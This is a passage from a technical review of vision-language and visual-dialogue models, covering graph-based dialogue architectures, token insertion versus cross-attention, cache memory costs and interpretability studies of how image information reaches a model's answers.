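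On VisDial, it wrote answers with an NDCG of 63.3 and an MRR of 52.6, both higher than GoG's. The model from *The Dialog Must Go On*, which has no graph but trained on extra machine-made dialogues, scored 64.5 and 52.1.

### How much the edges contribute

A graph module adds layers and parameters as well as edges, so a higher score does not prove that the edges helped. The most informative experiments change the edges or the messages and keep as much of the rest as possible. These are the closest comparisons for each design:

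| Model | Change | Measure | Full model | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | All edge weights set to 1 | MRR, VisDial v0.9 | 62.85 | 61.97 |
| CAG | No message passing | MRR, VisDial v0.9 | 67.56 | 65.73 |
| GoG | Spatial edges replaced by full connections | NDCG, VisDial v1.0 | 62.63 | 62.15 |
| GoG | Grammar edges replaced by full connections | NDCG, VisDial v1.0 | 62.63 | 62.24 |
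| GoG | Coreference edges replaced by full connections | NDCG, VisDial v1.0 | 62.63 | 62.31 |
| VD-GR | No hub nodes | NDCG, VisDial v1.0 | 64.32 | 64.11 |
| Kim and colleagues | No event, day or trip structure | Tracking accuracy, COMET | 80.6 | 80.2 |

CAG has the largest drop, but that test removes three rounds of computation along with the edges. Removing the history from CAG lowered MRR more, to 65.26. The test by Zheng and colleagues is better controlled, because the model with equal weights still passes messages for three rounds. In that test, learning which turns matter added 0.9 points.

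The GoG tests also include versions that keep a graph's layers but replace its edges with full connections. Doing this to the image graph lowered NDCG by 0.48, while removing the graph entirely lowered it by 0.67. By the same comparison, the edges account for about four-fifths of the question graph's contribution and half of the history graph's. These differences are small, though. A difference of 0.3 could easily be noise, because adding a history summary to LTMI changed its NDCG by about that much, raising it on one set and lowering it on the other.

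On COMET, most of the improvement over GPT-2 did not depend on the graph. Kim and colleagues' model beat GPT-2 by 2.7 points without the event, day and trip structure, and the structure added another 0.4. A version that used only events scored 81.1%, slightly higher than the standard version.

VD-GR is the best test of whether graphs help a strong pretrained model. On the test set, it scored 63.5 in NDCG and 68.7 in MRR, compared with 63.9 and 67.5 for the adapted ViLBERT. UTC, which adds two training objectives to the adapted ViLBERT but no graphs, scored 64.6 and 68.7. On the validation set, *VD-GR* reports a much larger gain over the adapted ViLBERT, from 61.0 to 64.3 in NDCG and from 67.2 to 69.9 in MRR. But Murahari and colleagues reported higher scores for the adapted ViLBERT on that set, 64.9 and 69.1. Compared with those, VD-GR's NDCG is 0.6 points lower and its MRR is only 0.8 points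 higher.

The graphs may help more after further training on the relevance scores. After this training, VD-GR reached an NDCG of 76.0 and kept an MRR of 58.3, while the adapted ViLBERT had 74.5 and 50.7.

Edges between turns should help most on questions that need the history. On VisDialConv, a set of such questions, VD-GR scored an NDCG of 60.4, about five points above the best attention model of Agarwal and colleagues. That comparison does not include the adapted ViLBERT, so pretraining could explain much of the gap. The model from *The Dialog Must Go On*, which has no graph, scored 59.3.

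### Wrong edges and longer conversations

GoG and VD-GR compute their edges before training and never revise them. If the coreference tool links "it" to the umbrella instead of the dog, the history graph passes on that error every time the model sees the dialogue. *VD-GR* suggests that such errors, expected mainly in the question and history graphs, limit the model's performance. VD-GR's pretrained layers can still connect "it" to the dog, because they do not use the edges.

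Models that infer their own edges do not need a parser but still depend on the object detector. If the detector misses the dog, the graph has no node for it, and message passing cannot recover its colour. This dependence also limits how much a graph can help with false premises. The graph of the umbrella scene would correctly have no collar node, but it would be the same if the detector had overlooked a real collar. The model would need other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

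In factor graph attention, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. Its 23 inputs form 253 pairs, and ten more turns would bring that to 43 inputs and 903 pairs. Schwartz and colleagues share weights across all earlier questions and across all earlier answers, which stops the number of parameters from growing, but the model still has to compute every pair. Sharing weights also improved their results.

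CAG compresses the whole history into one summary vector, so the amount of computation in its message passing depends on the number of objects and doesn't grow with the conversation. The disadvantage is that this vector has to hold everything useful from the earlier turns.

VD-GR has 260 million parameters, only 4% more than the adapted ViLBERT, but takes 1.05 hours per pass through the training data instead of 0.6. It also accepts at most 256 text tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long conversation would not fit. VisDial dialogues stop at ten questions, and COMET's average 4.4 turns, so neither dataset tests these graphs on longer conversations.

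### Scene graphs written as text

VD-GR's first author later moved away from fixed graphs. In the doctoral thesis *Methods and Applications for Multimodal Conversational Models*, Abdessaied (2025) writes that such graphs fail on data where the edges can't be worked out beforehand. A successor, MSTMixer, learns the edges and node vectors together. The last model in the thesis, V2Dial, handles both images and video, using expert modules that learn spatial and temporal features jointly.

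A model can also use a graph without a graph module. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph Thinking*, trained two open VLMs to write out parts of a scene graph before answering. A scene graph has objects as nodes, relations as edges, and attributes attached to the nodes. For the umbrella scene, such a model would name the dog, give the coordinates of a box around it and an estimated range of depths, and then state its colour. The model can attend to this text as it writes later words, so ordinary self-attention takes the place of message passing.

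Yang and colleagues found that existing VLMs were not good enough to build the training graphs alone because they miss small parts, judge depth poorly and identify relations unreliably. The team used a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to find objects, then zoomed in on each one to find its parts. A separate program estimated depth, and the team derived the relations from the bounding boxes, depths and parts. A language model turned the graphs into 120,000 training examples, most of them questions with worked reasoning.

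After training on these examples, the models went through reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, the right format and the nodes they named. One node reward required the contents of the box to match the description, as judged by another model, and the other required the object to be relevant to the question.

The trained models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in high-resolution photographs, the larger model's score rose from 76.4% to 89.0% and the smaller model's from 75.4% to 89.0%. The larger model also gained 5.8 points on CVBench-2D and 7.2 on CVBench-3D, which test spatial understanding, but only 2.0 on MMStar, a general benchmark.

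The results for the 3-billion model show what each stage of training added:

| Training | V* | CVBench-2D | CVBench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| New examples without the reasoning | 79.1 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| New examples with the reasoning | 83.2 | 75.5 | 69.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without node rewards | 85.9 | 76.2 | 69.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with node rewards | 89.0 | 77.8 | 72.3 |

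The written reasoning and the node rewards together contributed 7.2 of the 13.6 points gained on V*, and the new examples themselves and ordinary reinforcement learning contributed the rest. The V* score may overstate how well the method works on other tasks, because 20,000 of the 26,000 reinforcement learning questions came from the benchmark's own training set.

The experiments give more evidence about nodes than about edges. Yang and colleagues rewarded only nodes, because two objects can have several valid relations, so no single edge is the right one. The closest test of the edges is in the first stage of training, where adding reasoning that follows several edges, along with captions that trace the whole graph, raised the 3-billion-parameter model's V* score from 80.6 to 83.2.

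Rewarding correct boxes without rewarding relevance lowered the V* score from 85.9 to 85.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to name conspicuous objects unrelated to the question. It did best with both rewards, which fits the idea that a model has to pick the right objects as well as locate them correctly.

A written graph could help with the collar question, because the model would have to draw the collar's box around a patch of bare fur. During training, the judge should reject that box. In normal use there is no judge, so the model could still write down a collar, a box and the name "Max". These benchmarks also use single questions about single images, so they do not test whether a wrong node in one reply would cause errors in the next.

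## How current vision-language models take in images

Developers build most of today's VLMs by connecting a pretrained image encoder to a language model that can already hold a conversation, without adding a special network for dialogue. There are two ways to connect them. Token insertion places the visual tokens in the text sequence, where ordinary self-attention mixes them with the words. Cross-attention keeps the visual tokens outside the sequence, and separate layers process them and add the result to the text vectors. Most recent VLMs use insertion, including Qwen2.5-VL, which Yang and colleagues trained to write scene graphs.

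### Token insertion

An early example is LLaVA. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected an image encoder called CLIP to an open language model called Vicuna with a single learned matrix W:

H = W Z

Z holds the encoder's vector for each patch, and W converts these to the length of Vicuna's word vectors. The result, H, is a series of visual tokens that the language model processes like words.

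The first of two training stages updated only W, using 595,000 captioned images. The second updated both W and the language model, using 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning examples. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object positions, without access to the images.

In a conversation, the image appears once, next to the first question. For the umbrella scene, the sequence could be the visual tokens, "Is there an animal?", the reply about the dog, and then "What colour is it?" Let A(q | S) stand for attention in which q supplies the query and S supplies the keys and values. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the text vectors, and the n visual tokens y₁ … yₙ come after text position k, each layer computes this for a later position t:

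A(xₜ | x₁ … xₖ, y₁ … yₙ, xₖ₊₁ … xₜ)

The model applies a single attention softmax across words and image patches, so the token "it" can draw on both the word "dog" and the patches showing the dog in the same step. Unlike the recursive model of Niu and colleagues, it doesn't need a separate module to resolve the reference.

In these language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. When a picture of a dog comes before the question "What colour is it?", the question can therefore select information from the dog's visual tokens but can't change them. In LTMI and ViLBERT, by contrast, the image regions also attended to the text. LLaVA's training randomly put the image before or after the first question, and the question could affect the visual tokens only when it came before the image.

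The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more recent family of open models, with 2 to 235 billion parameters. A two-layer network replaces the single matrix and merges each 2 by 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches and becomes 1,024 visual tokens.

Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. This gives the language model both low-level and high-level features without lengthening the sequence. The original DeepStack added close-up crops, but *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that Qwen3-VL's extra features come from the same grid of patches, so they add no resolution. The benefit may be small. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical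 Report* (2026), which describes another open model, reports that DeepStack sped up training but brought no meaningful gain on benchmarks.

### Cross-attention layers

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, left a pretrained language model unchanged and put new layers between its existing ones. A module with 64 learned queries first reduces each image to 64 visual tokens. Each new layer then updates the text vector at position t to

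xₜ + tanh(α) × A(xₜ | y₁ … yₙ)

The gate α is one learned number per layer. It starts at 0, and tanh(0) is 0, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original language model. The image gains influence as α moves away from 0. A small feed-forward network with its own gate follows. Removing the gates lowered the overall score of the 3-billion-parameter version from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable.

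After training, α is the same for every word, so the gate can't reduce the image's influence for "the" and raise it for "brown". The rest of the layer has to learn that difference.

In Flamingo, each word attends directly only to the most recent image before it. Information from earlier images reaches the word only through the language model's self-attention over the text that followed them. Alayrac and colleagues found that this worked better than letting words attend directly to all earlier images. It also let Flamingo use 32 images at a time after training on sequences of at most five.

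On the VisDial validation set, the 80-billion-parameter Flamingo scored an NDCG of 56.8 with 32 examples in its prompt and 61.8 after further training on the dataset. Both are well below the 75.2 that Murahari and colleagues' model reached after training on the relevance scores.

### Five differences

Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, compared the two designs under matched conditions. In their basic cross-attention model, the new layers run in parallel with self-attention, and the model adds the two results:

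A(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ) + A(xₜ | y₁ … yₙ)

They identified five differences between this and insertion.

Cross-attention adds parameters because its layers have their own learned matrices, while insertion uses the same matrices for words and images. In the largest Llama 3 vision model, cross-attention added 100 billion parameters to the language model's 405 billion, according to *NVLM* (2024). Böhle and colleagues tried sharing the matrices between cross-attention and self-attention, which lowered accuracy slightly.

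**Joint attention.** With insertion, words and patches share one softmax. If the scores are 0 for the woman, 0 for the umbrella, 2 for the dog, and 3 for each of two earlier words, the two words get 0.81 of the weight and the dog gets 0.15. Cross-attention leaves the words out of the softmax, so the dog gets 0.79. Insertion therefore lets a model give the image little weight, whereas in cross-attention the weights on the visual tokens always sum to 1, even if none of the tokens matches the query. A version of cross-attention that included recent words in the softmax had about the same average accuracy as the basic version.

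Adding cross-attention to a layer gives it a second attention operation. Replacing every other self-attention layer with cross-attention avoids this extra operation, which saves computation but slightly lowers accuracy.

Inserted visual tokens pass through the whole language model, and each layer can refine them. With cross-attention, every layer instead uses the same encoder output. In a small test, also passing the visual tokens through the language model's feed-forward networks raised the average score from 54.7 to 56.0 but nearly doubled the memory needed for training.

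**Past images.** A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. Insertion adds every image to this cache and keeps it there, whereas the cross-attention model keeps only the latest image.

Böhle and colleagues measured the computing resources used on a single GPU with a 2-billion-parameter language model. The streaming test imitated live video captioning, with five text tokens for each new frame.

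| Design | Training speed (text tokens per second) | Training memory | Streaming speed (frames per second) | Streaming memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cross-attention | 1,817 | 32.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| With shared parameters | 1,845 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| With recent words in the softmax | 1,560 | 33.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Replacing self-attention layers | 1,995 | 29.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| With feed-forward updates | 1,504 | 57.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
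| Token insertion | 1,501 | 62.8 | 1.2 | 29.5 |

*CASA* gives no unit for memory, but gigabytes would fit, because two billion parameters at two bytes each take up 4 gigabytes, and the image encoder and cache need some more. In streaming, insertion was almost six times slower than basic cross-attention and used almost five times the memory. None of the four changes to cross-attention added nearly that much time or memory, so most of the gap probably comes from past frames accumulating.

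### Accuracy under matched training

Whether cross-attention or insertion is more accurate depends partly on whether the language model itself is trained. Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024), in *What matters when building vision-language models?*, built both versions from the same encoder and language model and averaged their scores on four benchmarks. When only the connecting parts were trained, cross-attention scored 66.7 and insertion 60.3. When the encoder and language model were also adapted, through small add-on matrices, insertion scored 69.5 and cross-attention 67.3. The insertion version also had fewer parameters, 8.3 billion against 10 billion, according to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024).

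This is probably because insertion can only change what goes into a fixed language model's existing layers, while cross-attention adds new layers that can be trained to process the image. Cross-attention also performed better with a fixed language model in a smaller comparison in *Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025).

Böhle and colleagues trained the language model in both versions, on the same data. Cross-attention scored 1.5% lower on average across nine benchmarks, but the gap varied with the type of image:

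| Benchmark | What it tests | Insertion | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Charts | 80.0 | 75.9 |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| GQA | Objects and relations in photographs | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| AI2D | School science diagrams | 64.6 | 66.2 |

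The choice of design seems to matter little for a photograph like the umbrella scene, but insertion has a clear advantage for a dense chart.

They also converted a finished insertion model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to cross-attention. Scores fell by 6.8% on average, and the InfographicVQA score fell from 75.1 to 57.4. This comparison is less even because they kept the language model fixed and trained the new layers for only 25,000 steps, so the drop may not be entirely due to the design.

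The two designs can also be combined. *NVLM* presents an insertion model, a cross-attention model and a hybrid, which inserts a small version of the whole image and uses cross-attention for detailed tiles. With 34 billion parameters, the insertion model processed 28.8 training examples per second, the hybrid 36.2 and the cross-attention model 50.6. At 72 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 60.2 and the insertion model 59.7 on MMMU, a set of college-level problems with images.

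None of these comparisons used a dedicated hallucination benchmark, and a literature search found no controlled comparison that did. The closest evidence comes from MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, some of which ask whether an object is present. In the *CASA* experiments, cross-attention scored higher on MME when both versions had the same training (1,731 to 1,676), but much lower when Qwen2.5-VL was converted to use it (1,910 to 2,224). These totals also cover many other skills, so they don't show which design hallucinates less.

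Zhang, Zhu and Tambe (2025), in *AttAnchor*, write that insertion models give better grounded answers than cross-attention models. They cite published results for models that also differ in their language models, training data and other ways. They also argue that insertion itself causes some hallucinations, because a word can end up hundreds of positions away from the patches it refers to, and the position encoding weakens attention over long distances. In tests on small open models, placing copies of prompt words next to matching patches improved scores on hallucination benchmarks by up to 15%. This supports the argument about distance, but the tests did not include a cross-attention model.

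### An image from ten turns ago

If the user uploads the umbrella photograph and asks ten questions about it, both designs still have every visual token at the tenth question. Insertion keeps the tokens in the cache, and cross-attention still has access to them because the photograph is the latest image. So even if the tenth question is the first about the dog's collar, either model can check the patches around the dog's neck.

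After the user uploads a second photograph, a model that uses insertion can still attend to the first, but in a cross-attention model like Flamingo or the one in *CASA*, new words cannot. The cross-attention model keeps only the text of the conversation and the cached vectors for that text, which may hold some visual information because the model computed them while it could still attend to the image. If nobody had mentioned the collar in the first photograph, the model might have no information about it.

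Böhle and colleagues reduced this loss with gist tokens, which are extra text tokens placed straight after an image. A gist token attends to the image through cross-attention, and later words can attend to the gist token through self-attention. For video, the gist token was the marker that Qwen2.5-VL's input format already places after each image, so a single marker must summarise up to 324 visual tokens.

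The converted Qwen2.5-VL scored 3.9% below the original on average across video benchmarks when it could use only the last frame and these markers. Letting it attend to all frames helped somewhat, for example raising its Video-MME score from 56.9 to 59.0.

Gist tokens may work less well in a conversation about photographs. The video frames were half a second apart, so a detail missing from one summary could be in the next, but two uploaded photographs may have nothing in common. The model also computes a gist token before it reads any later question, so the token would probably include the dog and the umbrella but might leave out the bare neck.

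### The cost of keeping images

If each image has n visual tokens and comes with T text tokens, then after m images an insertion model attends to m × (T + n) tokens for each new word, and a cross-attention model attends to m × T + n. With one image the totals are the same, so cross-attention saves little in a long conversation about a single photograph. With ten images of 1,156 tokens each and 100 text tokens per image, an insertion model attends to 12,560 tokens and a cross-attention model attends to 2,156.

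The memory needed also depends on the language model. According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has 28 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values. If each key and value has 128 components, the model stores 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 numbers per token, or about 115 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The 1,024-token photograph then needs about 117 megabytes, and ten of them need 1.2 gigabytes, compared with about 4 gigabytes for the model's parameters. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 256K tokens, which would need about 30 gigabytes.

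Newer models reduce this memory use while still using insertion. In Qwen3.5-2B, only 6 of the 24 layers use full attention. The others use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. By the same kind of estimate, each token takes up about 12 kilobytes.

Another way to save memory is to use fewer visual tokens per image. Laurençon and colleagues saw no benefit from more than 64, but three of their four benchmarks used ordinary photographs. When Böhle and colleagues compressed 1,156 tokens to 128, the average score on charts and documents fell from 74.2 to 62.7, while the score on general questions fell by only 2.8 points.

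A system can also delete cache entries during the conversation. This is harder with models that reason at length before answering. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Keep the Reasoning, Read the Image* when they tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Thinking. They asked it a question that required reasoning about a chart, then a simple one about what the chart shows. The cache could hold an average of 256 entries per attention head, and a learned rule chose which to delete. By the second question, the rule had deleted 97.9% of the image's entries. Much of this happened before the model began its first answer, leaving an average of 184.5 image entries per head. As the model reasoned and answered, its own text took up more of the cache, and the number of image entries per head fell to 12.5.

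Accuracy on the second question was 61.3% with the limited cache, versus 85.7% with a full cache. When the simple question came first, the limited cache lowered accuracy by only 8.3 points. Adding 128 entries to the shared budget raised accuracy after the reasoning to 71.3%, while reserving the same number for the image raised it to 79.0%. The team then moved all the visual entries to the computer's main memory, which is larger but slower than the GPU's. For each new word, the model temporarily swaps the most relevant visual entries for the least relevant text entries. With 386 entries per head on the GPU, accuracy came within 1.7 points of the full cache's.

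Deleting entries doesn't always lower quality. In *Make Each Token Count* (2026), the same kind of learned rule beat the full cache by 14% with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on MMDU, a benchmark of long conversations about several images. However, the rule was trained on similar conversations, so it may have learned what later questions tend to need. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rules based on current attention with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VisDial, and these did more damage in later turns than in the first.

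## The routes visual information takes to the reply

Even when every visual token is still in the cache, a correct answer doesn't show how the model got it. Suppose a model that uses token insertion answers "brown" to "What colour is it?" The model predicts the first word of its reply from the vector at the last position of the input, called the last token. That position can attend to the dog's visual tokens directly. It can also attend to the words of the question, which come after the image and may have picked up the colour in an earlier layer.

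Information about an object starts out in the visual tokens for the small part of the image where the object appears. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), replacing those tokens with an average token made a model fail to identify the object more often than replacing a similar number of other tokens did. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for three vision-language models, with a larger effect on finding an object than on naming it.

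### Cutting connections and swapping vectors

In attention knockout, researchers cut chosen connections and measure how much accuracy falls. They set the attention scores for those connections to −∞, which the softmax turns into weights of 0. The remaining weights still have to sum to 1, so they grow. If the attention weights from "it" are 0.79 to the dog and about 0.11 each to the woman and the umbrella, cutting the connection to the dog raises the other two weights to 0.5.

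Causal patching replaces vectors in one run of the model with vectors from another, without changing the connections. Suppose the dog sits to the right of the woman. Researchers ask "Where is the dog in relation to the woman?" about the photograph and a mirrored copy. They then run the original again, replacing some of its vectors, such as those for the question's words, with the corresponding vectors from the mirrored run. If the answer changes from "right" to "left", the model was using the replaced vectors to locate the dog.

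The restoration score measures the size of this effect:

restoration score = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_mirrored − P_original)

Each P is the probability of "left", the correct answer for the mirrored image. If that probability is 0.05 for the original image, 0.95 for the mirrored image and 0.77 after patching, the score is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. A score of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it changed the probability as much as replacing the whole image would.

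Another version of patching uses noise instead of a second image. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component of the model at a time and measures how much the correct answer recovers.

### Knockout studies from 2024

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested four LLaVA models on six types of question about photographs. They cut connections in nine neighbouring layers at a time. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, cutting the last token's connections to the question lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to about 30% on questions such as whether a door is wood or metal. Cutting its connections to the image had almost no effect for most types of question.

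Cutting the question off from the image had a much larger effect. In the lowest layers, this lowered the probability by about 60% on average, mostly because it blocked patches outside the relevant objects. Around layer 10, it caused a second drop of about 21% for four of the six question types, mostly because it blocked the objects' own patches. Zhang and colleagues concluded that general information about the scene reaches the question's words first, followed by details of the relevant objects, and that both then pass to the last token.

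Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked a larger model, InternVL2-76B, to describe 80 photographs. Another language model compared the objects in each description written under a knockout with those in the normal description, giving an F1 score that falls when objects are missing or new ones appear. Because the matching was imperfect, the score reached only about 0.8 even when a knockout had hardly any effect.

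When the words of the reply could not attend to the image, the F1 score was 0.4. The descriptions still named the main objects, so this information must have reached the reply through the words of the request, "describe the image". But the descriptions had fewer details and more errors, such as calling a man's white cap black. When the request could not attend to the image but the reply could, the F1 score was 0. The model produced apologies instead of descriptions, including one that denied having access to an image.

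The reply's attention to the image also seems to matter for details. When the model named an object, its attention in the middle layers peaked on or next to that object in up to 73% of cases. Kaduri and colleagues concluded that the request's words hold a summary of the image, while finer details come directly from the visual tokens.

### The direct and text-mediated routes

Knockout studies disagreed about which route models use. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tried to resolve this with causal patching. It tested Qwen3-VL-4B on three tasks: recognition (naming an object), spatial relations (saying where an object is relative to another), and localisation (saying where an object is in the image). The images were synthetic pictures of coloured shapes or natural images, mostly photographs. For natural images, the spatial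 tests used mirrored copies, and the recognition tests paired images of different objects with the same question, such as "What is the person holding?"

The team kept only pairs that the model answered correctly without patching. They then replaced the vectors for the question's words in every layer, so that the text and the image supported different answers. On natural images, recognition answers followed the image in 96.7% of cases, while spatial-relation answers followed the text in 91.4%. Recognition therefore used the direct route, from the visual tokens to the last token. Spatial relations used the text-mediated route, from the visual tokens through the question's words to the last token.

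Patching one layer at a time showed when the transfer happened. For spatial relations, swapping the visual tokens' vectors changed the answer in early layers, while swapping the question's vectors changed it in the middle layers. After the transfer, changing the visual tokens no longer had an effect.

For localisation, answers followed the image in all the synthetic cases but the text in 89.9% of the natural ones. Synthetic localisation images contain only one shape. Salazar and colleagues suggest that natural scenes contain distracting objects, so the model may first have to find the object named in the question.

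The format of the prompt could also change the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, recognition shifted towards the text-mediated route, although accuracy hardly changed. Rewording the question without changing the task or the answer format did not cause this shift.

Listed answers also mattered in *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a knockout study in which models chose between two descriptions of a video. On questions about causes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 81% accurate. Cutting off both the descriptions and the instruction from the video lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, while cutting off the reply from the video raised it by 0.25 points. Cutting off only the instruction lowered it by less than a point, so most of the visual information entered through the descriptions.

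Salazar and colleagues found the same main pattern in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and in InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. One exception was LLaVA, which used the text-mediated route for localisation even with synthetic images. The routes also stayed the same when the model had to continue an answer the researchers had started, such as "The dog is located at the".

### Why knockout can mislead

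Salazar and colleagues also ran knockouts on Qwen3-VL-4B. In a separate patching test, they replaced the image with noise and inserted the question's vectors from a run on the real image. The table compares the knockout and patching results. The knockout columns show changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Images | Task | Answers following patched question (%) | Last token cut off from image | Question cut off from image | Accuracy with noise image and patched question (%) |
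|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Recognition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Synthetic | Relations | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100.0 |
| Synthetic | Localisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Natural | Recognition | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9 |
| Natural | Relations | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9 |
| Natural | Localisation | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8 |

The problem is clearest in recognition, where patching showed that the model used the direct route, yet cutting that route didn't lower accuracy. The noise test showed that accuracy held because the question's words also contained enough information to identify the object, and the model could use it once the image no longer supplied a competing answer. Patching between two images can therefore show that the model normally uses a route, even when a knockout shows that it doesn't need that route.

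The 100% for synthetic localisation should be interpreted cautiously because the model's top choice was usually "center", which was not one of the four allowed answers. The correct direction ranked first among those four, but the restoration score was only 0.08.

Cutting the question off from natural images caused the largest drop in the table, lowering accuracy on spatial relations from 85.1% to about 50%. The model scored only 26.4% without an image, so some visual information was still reaching the reply. Some of it may have taken the direct route. The researchers never cut or patched the special tokens that mark the parts of the prompt, so some may also have passed through those.

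Patching can also miss information that a model uses. LLaVA-1.5-7B appeared to use the direct route to recognise shapes, but cutting its question off from the image lowered accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. One possible explanation is that the question's words carry a general signal that an image is present, which swapping the vectors would not reveal because both images in a pair would produce it. This would also fit the apologies that Kaduri and colleagues got from InternVL2.

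### Visual attention sinks

Attention weights are easier to collect than knockout or patching results, but they can be more misleading. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that some visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B receive a lot of attention whatever word the model is processing. These tokens, which they call visual attention sinks, are mostly in the background of the image. Language models have similar sinks, such as punctuation marks and the token that marks the start of the text.

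A sink's vector has extremely large values in a few fixed components. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are components 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096, the same ones as for the start-of-text token. For a vector x, Kang and colleagues compute

φ(x) = max |x_d| / √(mean of all squared components)

where d ranges over those fixed components. They count a visual token as a sink if φ is at least 20. If all components were the same size, φ would be 1. At 20, a single component accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length.

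Blocking attention from the text to the sinks hardly changed the model's performance, while blocking attention to an equal number of random visual tokens lowered it substantially. This can happen because a token's influence depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. A background patch with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05. The dog's patch, with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2, contributes a vector of length 0.2, which is four times as long.

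A reply may therefore ignore a patch that receives high attention, or use the image even when attention to it is low. For spatial relations, the last token can get the necessary information from the question's words. The same caution applies to findings that attention to the image falls as a reply gets longer. Salazar and colleagues also point out that methods for raising the last token's attention to the image affect only the direct route.

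### A single-token gate

Some models send most of the visual information through one token. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, two natively multimodal models, which were trained from scratch on both images and text and can generate both. In these models, the token that marks the end of an image collects information about the whole picture, and later words get much of their visual information from it.

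The researchers cut the text off from either this end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it. These are the resulting scores for captions of COCO photographs, where higher is better:

| Model | No knockout | End-of-image token cut | Other image tokens cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Patching supported the result. The team replaced the end-of-image token's vector with one from a picture of another animal. At the best layers, the swap made the other animal the more probable answer in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. It had no measurable effect on LLaVA.

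In Emu3, at least, visual information also reaches the text by routes other than the gate. On visual question answering, cutting Emu3's other image tokens lowered its score from 0.57 to 0.42, while cutting the gate lowered it only to 0.48. The ability to generate images does not seem to be enough to produce a gate. Janus and VILA-U also generate images, but they started from pretrained language models, and their visual information reaches the text through many tokens.

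The end-of-image token resembles the gist tokens that Böhle and colleagues added on purpose, and like them it may leave out details needed to answer a later question. Serra and colleagues reduced the model's dependence on one token by blocking access to it during further training, which made the model send the information through other tokens.

### How much of the information is in the text

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, measured where information about the answer is stored in each layer. They averaged the vectors of the visual tokens into one vector and those of the question's words into another, then split the information about the answer into four parts:

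total = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is the information available from either vector alone, U_V is available only from the visual vector, U_L only from the question's vector, and S only from the two together. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, U_V was highest near the first layer and then declined. U_L rose sharply from around layer 19 of 32 and reached about 82% of the total at the end, compared with about 6% for U_V.

The 82% refers to where the information is, not where it came from, so it does not measure the language prior. By the last layers, the question's vectors already include information from the image. Wu and colleagues argue that this is why cutting connections to the image in late layers can have little effect, even when the answer depends on the image.

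The exact figures are less reliable than the overall trend. A choice between left and right carries at most 1 bit, but the estimated total for questions about spatial relations is about 20 bits. Wu and colleagues describe their estimates as a proxy rather than an exact decomposition. S is below 2% in the abstract, but between 2.5% and 11% when calculated from the detailed results for the last layer, depending on the type of question. Averaging the visual tokens could also hide details that occupy only a few patches, such as the dog's bare neck, and so understate the direct route.

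### Routes across several turns

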